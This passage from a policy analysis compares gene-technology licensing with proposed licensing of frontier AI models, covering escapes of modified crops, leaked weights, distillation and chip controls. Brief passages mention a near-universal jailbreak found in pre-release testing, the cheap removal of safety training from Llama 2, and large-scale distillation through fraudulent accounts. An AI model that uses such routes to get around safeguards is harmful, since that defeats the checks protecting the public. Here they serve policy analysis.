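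Australia had its own political delay soon after its scheme began. In 2003 the Regulator licensed two companies' modified canola for commercial release, having found that it posed no greater risk than ordinary canola. Most canola-growing states then banned the modified crop. National policy allowed states to do this to protect their markets, and some farmers and grain traders feared losing customers who wanted unmodified grain. New South Wales and Victoria allowed modified canola in 2008 and Western Australia in 2010, but mainland South Australia waited until 2020. An independent review for the South Australian government estimated in 2018 that the ban had cost the state's canola growers up to A$33 million, and found no general price premium to make up for it. Tasmania still has a moratorium.

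Critics of GMO regulation most often cite Golden Rice. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists described the first version of the rice in 2000. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the planting permit in April 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

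This estimate assumes that a useful version of golden rice was ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers didn't produce a much better one until 2005. Breeders then struggled to move the trait into local varieties without reducing the harvest, as the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have emphasised. Regulation and opposition still added years, partly by making field trials slow and expensive, but they can't explain the whole delay.

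States could likewise ban an AI model that a regulator had approved on good evidence, or a court could suspend the approval. The three bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal licence would not guarantee a national market. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance the grounds on which states may still block a model. Australia did this for GM canola, but the grounds were broad enough to keep the crop out of some states for 17 years.

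### Did regulation save the technology?

Powles and Yusoff do not explain in detail how regulation "saves" innovation, but it may do so by maintaining public support. A serious accident with an unlicensed organism could have turned the public against the whole field, while a strict and open regulator gave people a reason to accept it.

The safety record is at least consistent with this. Lubieniechi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the US National Academies, which found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. They also cite 4,485 risk assessments around the world, all of which found the commercial crops no riskier than comparable ones. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from ISAAA's count of approvals, which would exclude any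 application that a regulator rejected as too risky.

Public support in Australia is moderate. In a 2024 survey that OGTR published, 53% of people supported the use of gene technology in food, and attitudes had changed less over the previous decade than in earlier years. Powles and Yusoff report that more than 60% of the population worries about gene technology, about the same share as worries about AI. People may accept a technology and still worry about it. The figures suggest that a trusted regulator may help people tolerate a technology without making it popular.

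The wider record gives limited support to the claim that strict rules created confidence in modified crops. Europe had strict rules, but Europeans were not among the most willing to grow the crops, while American farmers adopted them quickly under lighter rules. In Australia, most canola-growing states banned modified canola after the national regulator had approved it. European attitudes also owed much to food scandals of the 1990s that were unrelated to gene technology, such as the mad cow disease crisis. Regulation probably helped by giving opponents a place to raise objections and companies a decision they could point to, but the available evidence does not show that the technology would have failed without it.

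### Harms that never happened

Supporters of licensing can argue that modified organisms caused so little harm because regulators controlled them, while critics can argue that the organisms were never very dangerous. Either explanation would account for the record.

Numbers do not settle the dispute. If none of the 188 releases licensed in Australia caused serious harm, and if they count as independent trials, the rule used earlier for tests without failures gives about 95% confidence that the true rate of serious harm was below 3/188, or 1.6% per licence. That is a loose limit when even one case might be disastrous. It also covers only licensed releases, so it does not show what the rate would be without licences. The data omit projects that scientists dropped because they expected a refusal.

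Tests on a genetically modified pea may have prevented an allergy problem or stopped a useful crop because of a false alarm. In 2005 scientists reported that a field pea modified by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, to resist weevils had provoked immune reactions in mice. The pea carried a gene from a bean but made a slightly different form of the bean's protein. CSIRO abandoned the project before the pea reached the market, and people often cite the case as proof that testing before release works. In 2013 other researchers found that mice also reacted to the ordinary bean protein, so the modified pea may have been no more hazardous than beans.

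Changes in the rules give better evidence of what licensing prevented. The lack of new harms after the NIH relaxed its early laboratory guidelines suggests that the strictest controls had prevented little harm. Regulators can get such evidence only if they relax rules in steps and keep monitoring for harm afterwards.

An AI regulator could collect better evidence from the start. It could, for example, randomly assign some low-risk licensees to a lighter reporting schedule and compare their incidents with those of the rest. It could also require developers to record any dangerous behaviour they find in testing before release and what they change as a result. Neither method would measure protection against a rare catastrophe, because a regulator cannot responsibly remove safeguards to see whether one happens.

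### Who pays for the regulator

Australia is starting to move some of the cost to applicants. OGTR's *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the Gene Technology Regulatory Scheme* (2026) sets out an increase of A$6.8 million over four years from July 2026, the first rise in the scheme's base funding since 2002. OGTR will also introduce fees in two phases. Applicants will pay half the actual cost of assessing a commercial licence and a quarter for clinical and field trials, while pure research will remain free. The first phase also includes an annual licence fee and charges for certifying facilities. Extending fees to every type of application will require new legislation, and people with limited ability to pay will keep some protection.

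Governments had considered fees before. In 2013 the health department commissioned an economic analysis of the industry as part of work on a fee model, according to LabOnline's *Consultation on cost recovery for gene technology regulator* (2013). A KPMG report on earlier plans, described in LabOnline's *Biotechs fear OGTR cost recovery could quash R&D*, found that about 94% of OGTR's users were publicly funded and had little spare money. Charging them would mostly have moved public money from research to regulation. OGTR now considers fees feasible because more of the work is commercial, particularly in vaccines and gene therapies.

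Frontier AI is in nearly the opposite position. A few companies do most of the work and could pay the whole cost of assessment, so an AI regulator would have little reason to wait 25 years before charging them. The Australian discount for research would need changing, because an AI company can describe almost any training run as research. Fees based on the amount of computation would be harder to avoid. They would also rise with the regulator's workload, unlike OGTR's base funding, which did not increase for 24 years while applications became more numerous and complex. The money should still go through the treasury, for the reasons given in the previous section.

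### Entry costs and incumbents in AI

A licence would cost little compared with training a frontier model. If approval cost US$43 million, as it does for a crop, it would add about 4% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. But the same sum would be almost 9% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer subject to the main duties of California's SB 53, and it could exceed the budget of a start-up training a more specialised model.

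The barrier to newcomers would therefore depend on where the compute threshold was set and how much work the first step involved. A short notification and a standard set of tests should be enough for most of them. The government could reduce the cost further by running common tests itself. Each seed company pays for its own feeding studies, but once someone has built a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, many developers can use it.

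Incumbent AI companies might try to shape the rules in their favour. They have the most expertise, so officials would ask them to help write the standards, and a company could recommend the safeguards it had already built. The evidence from GMO licensing is mixed. Large seed companies have long campaigned for lighter rules, which suggests that they don't see regulation simply as protection from competitors. But they can dislike paying for approval and still benefit when a smaller rival cannot afford it.

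The leading AI companies' support for licensing is weak evidence for or against it, because they may believe their own warnings and also expect to cope with the rules better than anyone else. It is more useful to check whether a new company could meet each requirement using published methods. If a standard effectively requires one developer's private software or data, the regulator should rewrite the standard or make that developer share what others need.

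### Delay against error

A review is worth its delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefit that people lose while waiting:

*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*

Here *p* is the amount by which the review reduces the probability of a disaster, *H* is the size of the disaster, *b* is the monthly benefit the new model would add beyond existing models, and *t* is the delay in months. If Heron would add US$1 billion of benefit a month, a two-month delay for review costs US$2 billion. If the disaster would cost US$1 trillion, the review has to reduce its probability by more than 0.2 percentage points to justify that delay.

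Nobody knows *p*, for the same reason that nobody knows how many accidents the gene rules prevented. Developers can estimate *b* and *t* much better, so a debate about figures will tend to favour speed. A regulator faces the opposite pressure, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but may never notice a cure that came late. Australian law adds to the pressure for caution by leaving benefits out of the decision.

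Delaying a product does the most harm when nothing else can do its job. Another weedkiller-tolerant canola gives farmers one more option, while Golden Rice was meant for children who had few other sources of vitamin A. Most new AI models are like the canola, since customers already have a model that is nearly as good. A model that can find serious software flaws before attackers do may be an exception. In June 2026, Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A licensing authority could similarly give a few vetted users early access while it was still assessing the model for general release.

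The launch of Fable 5 also illustrates the danger of releasing a model quickly. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method of bypassing the safeguards on many kinds of request. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in what the company called a "brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. The newsletter codingwithroby describes this as a government suspension.

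Customers lost the model for 19 days, which was disruptive but far shorter than any of Australia's time limits for deciding a licence application. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it had kept the weights. When a mistake is that easy to reverse, a regulator can reasonably decide within a few weeks and rely on monitoring to catch what it missed. It should take much longer to decide on a request to publish the weights, because they could not be withdrawn afterwards.

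## How copying and diffusion weaken a licence

Genetically modified organisms copy themselves. A farmer can save seed from a modified soybean crop and plant it the next year without the developer's help, and pollen can accidentally carry an inserted gene into a neighbour's field. Ease of copying therefore does not by itself rule out gene regulation as a model for AI. The more important questions are how fast the copies spread, whether officials can find them, and how many people want to keep them.

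### Five organisms that escaped

GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, counted six cases between 2000 and 2008 in which unauthorised modified crops got into American food, animal feed, or crops meant for either. There was no evidence that any had harmed people or animals, but several were expensive. The table covers two of these cases and three from elsewhere.

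| Organism | How it spread | How people found it | Cost | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize, United States, 2000 | Pollen, and mixing of grain after harvest | Outside testers found it in taco shells | US$26–288 million in lost revenue for growers, on one estimate | Removed it |
| LibertyLink rice, United States, 2006 | Unknown | A rice company found traces | Settlement of up to US$750 million | Legalised it in the US within months |
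| Insect-resistant cotton, India, 2001 | A company sold it as ordinary seed | The government tested a packet | State purchase of the crop; total unknown | Ordered its destruction, then approved a rival's seed with the same gene |
| Herbicide-tolerant soy, Brazil, from the late 1990s | Farmers used seed smuggled from Argentina | It was common knowledge | US$277 million to test one year's crop, on a farm group's estimate | Legalised it |
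| Orange petunias, worldwide, 2017 | Breeders used modified plants unknowingly | Scientists noticed the colour | Destruction of stock; total unknown | Removed them; the US later legalised some |

StarLink maize made an insect-killing protein called Cry9C. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not rule out that the protein caused allergies, so in 1998 it approved the maize only for animal feed and industrial use. According to the EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), farmers planted 350,000 acres of it in 2000, less than half a percent of the American maize crop. But wind carries maize pollen, and grain from many farms passes through the same trucks and silos, so the protein got into human food even from that small area.

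Food companies recalled more than 300 products, and the developer, Aventis, asked EPA to cancel the approval. Mills and grain handlers then ran more than 4 million tests and diverted maize that tested positive. EPA's high-end estimate of how much Cry9C a person ate fell from 57 micrograms a day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. The recall worked, but undoing three seasons of planting took years. EPA also stopped approving such crops for animal feed alone.

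Aventis never applied to sell the LibertyLink rice that escaped. According to farmdoc, a University of Illinois farm information service, the company began field-testing it in December 1998, and the rice seller Riceland found traces of it in January 2006. Investigators learned that a Louisiana research station had grown both the modified rice and a contaminated conventional variety between 1999 and 2001. They could not prove that the two had mixed there, and the government took no enforcement action.

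In November 2006 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) deregulated the rice because it closely resembled one the department had already approved, but foreign buyers did not have to accept that decision. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and Europe rejected so many shipments after testing that the trade effectively ended. Rice futures fell by nearly 14%, according to farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. Bayer, which had bought Aventis's crop business, agreed to the US$750 million settlement after about 11,000 farmers had sued (DW, 2011). By comparison, EPA fined Syngenta US$1.5 million for mistakenly selling an unapproved maize over four years. Civil liability gave companies a much stronger reason to prevent escapes than regulators' fines did.

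While Indian officials were making the seed company Mahyco repeat its field trials of modified cotton, they learned that another company, Navbharat Seeds, was already selling cotton with the same gene. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), the committee responsible for approvals ordered officials on 18 October 2001 to uproot and burn the crop and arrange compensation for farmers. Gujarat's government replied that the cotton covered nearly 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked it twice. On 31 October the committee instead told the state to buy the remaining cotton, destroy the seed and store the fibre.

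The national government approved Mahyco's cotton in March 2002, the day after a farmers' rally demanding deregulation, as the political scientist Herring notes. Legal seed did not end the illegal trade. Press Information Bureau's *GEAC Gives Its Approval for Largescale Trial of RCH 2 Bt Cotton* records the committee's concern in June 2003 about reports of illegal production in Gujarat. A newer cotton that tolerates weedkiller has also spread without approval. Its developer withdrew an application in 2016 and Bayer resubmitted it in 2021, but Down To Earth's *Silent spread* found farmers using such seed while approval was still pending.

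Growers in Brazil began secretly planting modified soy in the second half of the 1990s, according to Global Issues' *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil* (2013). Regulators approved it in 1998, but a court suspended the approval. Schnepf (2003), in *Genetically Engineered Soybeans*, cites an estimate that modified soy made up 80% of the crop in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul by 2003. China, the largest importer, would accept modified soy only if the exporting country had approved it, and rejected Brazil's application in January 2003.

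Brazil's government then let farmers sell the illegal harvest. In September it allowed another season's planting, though only in Rio Grande do Sul, according to Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003). The agriculture minister, who favoured the soy, and the environment minister, who opposed it, both accepted that strict enforcement would mean burning the crops and imprisoning growers. The biosafety law of 2005, *Lei 11.105*, made the provisional registrations permanent.

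The petunias carried a maize gene that German researchers had put into the species about three decades earlier. According to *Great Cause—Small Effect*, the favoured explanation is that people forgot the plants' origin during a series of company mergers. Scientists noticed the unusual orange flowers in Helsinki's public flower beds in 2015, and Finnish authorities confirmed in 2017 that the plants were modified. Voorhuijzen, Prins and colleagues (2020) report in *Molecular Characterization and Event-Specific Real-Time PCR Detection of Two Dissimilar Groups* that the United States then found at least 124 unauthorised varieties. European laboratories also discovered a second group of petunias with a different inserted gene.

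Dutch and German advisers considered the risk from the genetically engineered orange petunias negligible, but breeders had to withdraw and destroy the plants because nobody had authorised them. In January 2021 the United States deregulated 15 of the varieties and their descendants, according to APHIS's *USDA Announces Deregulation of Petunias Developed Using Genetic Engineering*.

### Why some recalls worked

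Officials managed to remove StarLink and the petunias partly because few people had much to lose. Millers could use other maize, and gardeners could plant other flowers. Indian cotton growers and Brazilian soy growers believed that the illegal seed saved them money, and there were enough of them to frighten a government. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2012) concluded that enforcement in Gujarat had been possible, and found no obvious safety consequences from the illegal seed. If enforcement was possible, the obstacle was political more than technical.

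A capable AI model with leaked weights would be more like the cotton than the petunias. Businesses could come to depend on it within weeks and would then ask the government to legalise it. Legalisation would reward those who had ignored the law over competitors who had lost time and customers by waiting for a licensed model.

Early discovery helps to contain an escape. In 2002 American inspectors found maize growing among ordinary soybeans. A company had modified the maize to make a protein for a pig vaccine. The soybeans were harvested before the company had removed the maize, and the mixture went into a grain store holding 500,000 bushels. USDA traced it before any soybeans left the store and ordered the whole stock destroyed. An AI company can also contain a stolen copy of a model if it finds the copy on a single rented server, but it will usually have much less time to act.

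### Gene drives

The five organisms spread mostly because people planted or traded them. A gene drive can spread through a wild population without such help. Normally an animal with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. A common type of drive makes a protein that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

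Suppose that this copying never fails, that the drive does its carriers no harm, and that the animals mate at random. Only an animal that inherited no drive from either parent can pass on a chromosome without it. If the share of chromosomes without the drive is *q*, it will therefore be *q*<sup>2</sup> in the next generation. Starting with the drive on 1% of chromosomes, the share that carries it after *n* generations is

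1 − 0.99<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>

This comes to 72% after seven generations and more than 99% after nine. In practice, some cuts heal in a way that makes the chromosome resistant, which slows or stops the drive. Even so, Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2018 that a female-sterilising drive had spread to every mosquito in two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and that both populations then died out.

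Australia requires a licence for contained work with gene drives, and according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR), this includes work with viral vectors that could give an organism a drive. A few escaped animals might be enough to spread a drive, so a licence required only for release would come too late. The same reasoning supports licensing the training and internal use of an AI model, because a single stolen copy of the weights is enough to start its spread. The weights could spread more freely than a gene drive, which passes only between animals that can interbreed and has to wait for each generation to mature.

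### A tonne of seed and a terabyte of weights

Assume that a farmer sows 60 kilograms of soy per hectare and harvests 3,000 kilograms, all of it usable as seed. Each harvest then multiplies the seed fiftyfold. One tonne becomes 50 tonnes, then 2,500, then 125,000, which is enough to plant

125,000 / 0.06 ≈ 2.1 million hectares.

Schnepf used more cautious figures of 75 kilograms of seed and a harvest of 2.8 tonnes per hectare. At those rates, each harvest yields about 37 times the seed planted, and three harvests produce enough seed to plant about 690,000 hectares. With one crop a year, either result takes about three years. On the faster assumption, the growers also need some 42,000 hectares of land for the third crop, and an area that large is hard to hide.

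The weights of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, fill about a terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a link that carries one gigabit (10<sup>9</sup> bits) a second, a copy takes

(8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) / 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If everyone who has a copy keeps sending out new ones at that speed, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours and passes 1,000 within a day. A company can limit how fast data leaves its own servers, but this slows only the first copy.

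In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta's plan had the same weakness as the approval of StarLink for animals only, since both relied on everyone who handled the product to keep it within a permitted group. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but in July it released a successor, Llama 2, which almost any business could use. The leak may not have influenced that decision.

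A regulator could still order a recall of published weights. Most people download models from a few large websites, so removing the files there would deter casual users and companies that care about the law. It would do little to stop people who already had a copy or were determined to find one. The StarLink recall succeeded partly because maize has to be replanted each year, so the stock shrank once farmers stopped planting it. Copies of a model would not dwindle in this way, because a file left on a disk for five years still works as well as when it was downloaded.

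Developers could make stolen copies less useful by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved chips. The nearest equivalent in agriculture is seed that grows into a sterile plant, which forces farmers to buy new seed every year. Brazil's 2005 law, which legalised the copied soy, also made it a crime to use or sell genetic technologies that restrict use, punishable by two to five years in prison. Businesses might be just as hostile to AI models that a supplier or government could switch off remotely. Anyone who published weights deliberately would have no reason to encrypt them.

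### Finding the copies

Once someone suspected that a plant was modified, a laboratory could usually confirm it from a leaf or a seed. DNA tests also work on descendants, and European laboratories used them to trace dozens of petunia varieties to two original modifications. But the tests have limits. Baal's *All eyes (and ears) on the gene tech bill* describes a scare over imported maize in New Zealand in 2000, when testers examined some 49,000 seeds and could conclude only that any modified seed made up less than 0.05% of the batch. Gene-edited plants can be harder or even impossible to detect.

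Inspectors also need to know what to look for. GAO reported that USDA lacked the resources to develop its own genetic tests for the land around field trials. The department relied on developers to supply a method and samples voluntarily, which they did. An AI licence should make the equivalent compulsory by requiring the developer to deposit information that identifies the model. An inspector who obtained a suspicious file could then immediately recognise an exact copy of Heron, and could probably recognise a modified one too.

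Getting hold of the file is the harder problem. Modified cotton has to grow in a field, where an inspector can pick a leaf, but an outsider can't take a sample of a model on a private computer. If someone sells access to the model, testers can ask it questions and compare its answers with Heron's. A criminal group that keeps the model for itself has no need to let them. Self-reporting would not help either, because a thief will not report the theft, and most of the crop violations known to USDA came from developers' own reports.

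### Altering and imitating a released model

StarLink maize made the same protein wherever it spread, so officials could use one test and one risk assessment for every copy. But users can change an AI model after its release. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research reported that they had undone the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than US$200. Users can also train a model in new skills, so an assessment made before publication may not cover what the model can do a year later.

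Distillation lets a rival imitate a model by training on its answers, without obtaining its weights. In March 2023 Stanford researchers did this by training one of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They spent less than US$600 on data and training. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model on simple instructions.

Critics soon argued that such models mainly copied the style of the original. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that human raters initially liked the imitations, but more careful tests showed little improvement in factual accuracy. Distillation has worked better since developers began applying it to step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming.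 The model being trained still needs a good foundation, so distillation helps competent developers catch up more than it helps beginners.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 50 trillion used to train Heron. A company could miss such a small amount if the requests came from many accounts that looked ordinary.

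Gene technology has no close counterpart to distillation. A breeder who wants a crop's inserted trait usually has to cross it with a plant that carries the gene, and a laboratory can then find the gene in the offspring. A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights. Researchers have shown that a hidden statistical pattern in the original's answers can sometimes be detected in the imitation, but a rival can weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers. A licence for general access could require developers to verify large customers, limit how much each can collect and report suspected distillation. These rules would slow imitation but could not stop it, because customers can save the answers they pay for.

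### The lead over open-weight models

A licence can keep a capability out of general circulation only until someone beyond the regulator's reach publishes a model that has it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed models on the market. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and put the average at about three months in October 2025, but it used different measures each time, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much.

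Such estimates probably make open-weight models look closer than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. But even a generous estimate of the lead is short compared with the time Australian licensing can take. Suppose a foreign developer is six months behind Heron and publishes its model's weights. The four Australian time limits that Heron would face add up to 28 months, so the public could download an equivalent model 22 months before the regulator had finished. The proposed Australian permit, which has a limit of 30 business days, would leave Heron most of its six-month lead.

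A short lead is still useful if governments treat it as a warning. When assessors find that a licensed model can discover serious flaws in common software, they can expect an open-weight model to do the same before long, and software companies can use the time in between to repair the flaws. A six-month lead is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing a new vaccine or improving outbreak detection usually takes longer.

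A country can forbid its own companies to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. That would remove some of the supply, and it could matter a great deal if those companies were well ahead of foreign ones. Otherwise, the rule would mostly move users to foreign models that the country's regulator had never examined.

### Chips as a point of control

So far, AI regulators have mostly looked worse placed than GMO regulators, but they have one large advantage. Laboratories around the world can modify a bacterium with inexpensive equipment, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is unusually suitable for regulation because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines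 that print the most advanced ones.

Heron's training takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a 90-day run needs about 48,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 67 megawatts. A regulator could find such a site through chip sales, electricity contracts or satellite pictures.

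How long this lasts depends on what the regulator is trying to control. The table assumes that the computation needed to match Heron halves every eight months, as in earlier sections, and that chip speed doubles every two years.

| Years after Heron | Operations needed to match it | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 48,000 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,000 |
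| 4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 190 |
| 6 | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 12 |

After four years, a medium-sized company could train a model equal to Heron in an ordinary server room. The last row is the least reliable, since nobody knows whether such rapid gains can continue for six years. But the trend would have to be much slower to keep Heron's abilities restricted to a few large sites for a decade.

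Control over the frontier itself could last longer. The most capable model of 2030 will probably still need a large data centre, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make better models. A licensing authority could therefore still see each new level of capability first. Whether that is enough depends on how well the newest models can protect people against the older ones. They may be good at repairing software, but a software update cannot make people immune to a new virus.

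There are also ways around control through chips. Developers have already trained smaller models across computers in several countries, a method that could eventually let them replace one conspicuous site with many small ones. Chips can also be smuggled. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A single buyer with all 140,000 could do almost three runs of Heron's size at once. But smuggled chips do not multiply as seed does, so a customs service that stops most shipments does lasting good. Stopping most of the soy seed at Brazil's border would only have delayed its spread by a season or two.

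Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold Heron's weights, and four are enough if the weights are compressed to a quarter of their size. An attacker who wants advice on making a pathogen needs no more than that. Large-scale use is easier to control. If each set of 13 chips can serve 50 copies at once, a thief who wants 5,000 automated researchers needs 1,300 chips and will probably have to rent them. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent that many and to report suspicious use, which would restrict the most demanding uses of a stolen model even after its weights had spread.

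### Imports, exports and remote use

Importing a GMO is a "dealing" under Australian law, so it needs authorisation just as growing one does. Officials can enforce this because seed arrives as a physical object that they can hold and test. An AI law could define downloading foreign weights as an import, but customs officers would not see the download. The AI import rule would mostly affect companies that are audited or have a reputation to protect. Those companies are also the most likely to run a model on a large scale, so the rule would have some effect.

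The main international agreement on living modified organisms is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000. The importing country must be notified and give its consent before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment. It has 270 days to decide, and silence does not count as consent. Grain for food, feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, although much of it could sprout if planted. More than 170 countries have joined, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not.

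Advance consent suits a shipment with one destination. Publishing weights online sends them to every country at once, so a rule that required each country's consent would let any government stop the publication everywhere. If governments took the full 270 days to decide, many models would also be out of date by then. A more workable treaty would require a developer to notify other governments some weeks before publication and share the risk assessment, without giving them a veto.

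Crops approved in one country and refused in another caused expensive disputes, even when everyone knew which shipments were involved. American farmers grew Syngenta's Viptera maize legally, but China had not approved it and began rejecting shipments in late 2013. Syngenta later agreed to pay US$1.51 billion to settle claims from farmers and others in the grain trade. Importing countries had influence over such crops because refusing a shipment cost exporters money. China's refusal of Brazilian soy pushed Brazil to change its own law. A country that objects to a foreign open-weight model lacks this influence because there is no shipment to refuse.

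Remote use is harder still to fit into gene technology law, because no object crosses the border. A person in Sydney can use a model in another country while its weights stay there. The law can regulate the service instead. The EU's AI Act also applies to companies based elsewhere if they offer models in the EU. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month while it made changes. OpenAI had reason to comply because it wanted Italian customers. An anonymous operator who takes payment in cryptocurrency would have less to lose, and users could hide their location.

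Regulators can have a remotely served model withdrawn more easily than exported seed, because the provider can end access for a whole country in minutes. Two governments that trusted each other could use this by recognising each other's licences and agreeing to pass on orders to suspend a model. They could start by sharing incident reports, which requires less trust.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The negotiations would include the United States and China, the countries with the leading closed and open-weight developers, because both belong to the G20. The Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, never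 bound the United States. Disclosure and independent checks would give other governments some of the information that an importing country receives under the Protocol. A right to refuse a foreign model would be much harder to agree on, and nearly impossible to enforce for published weights.
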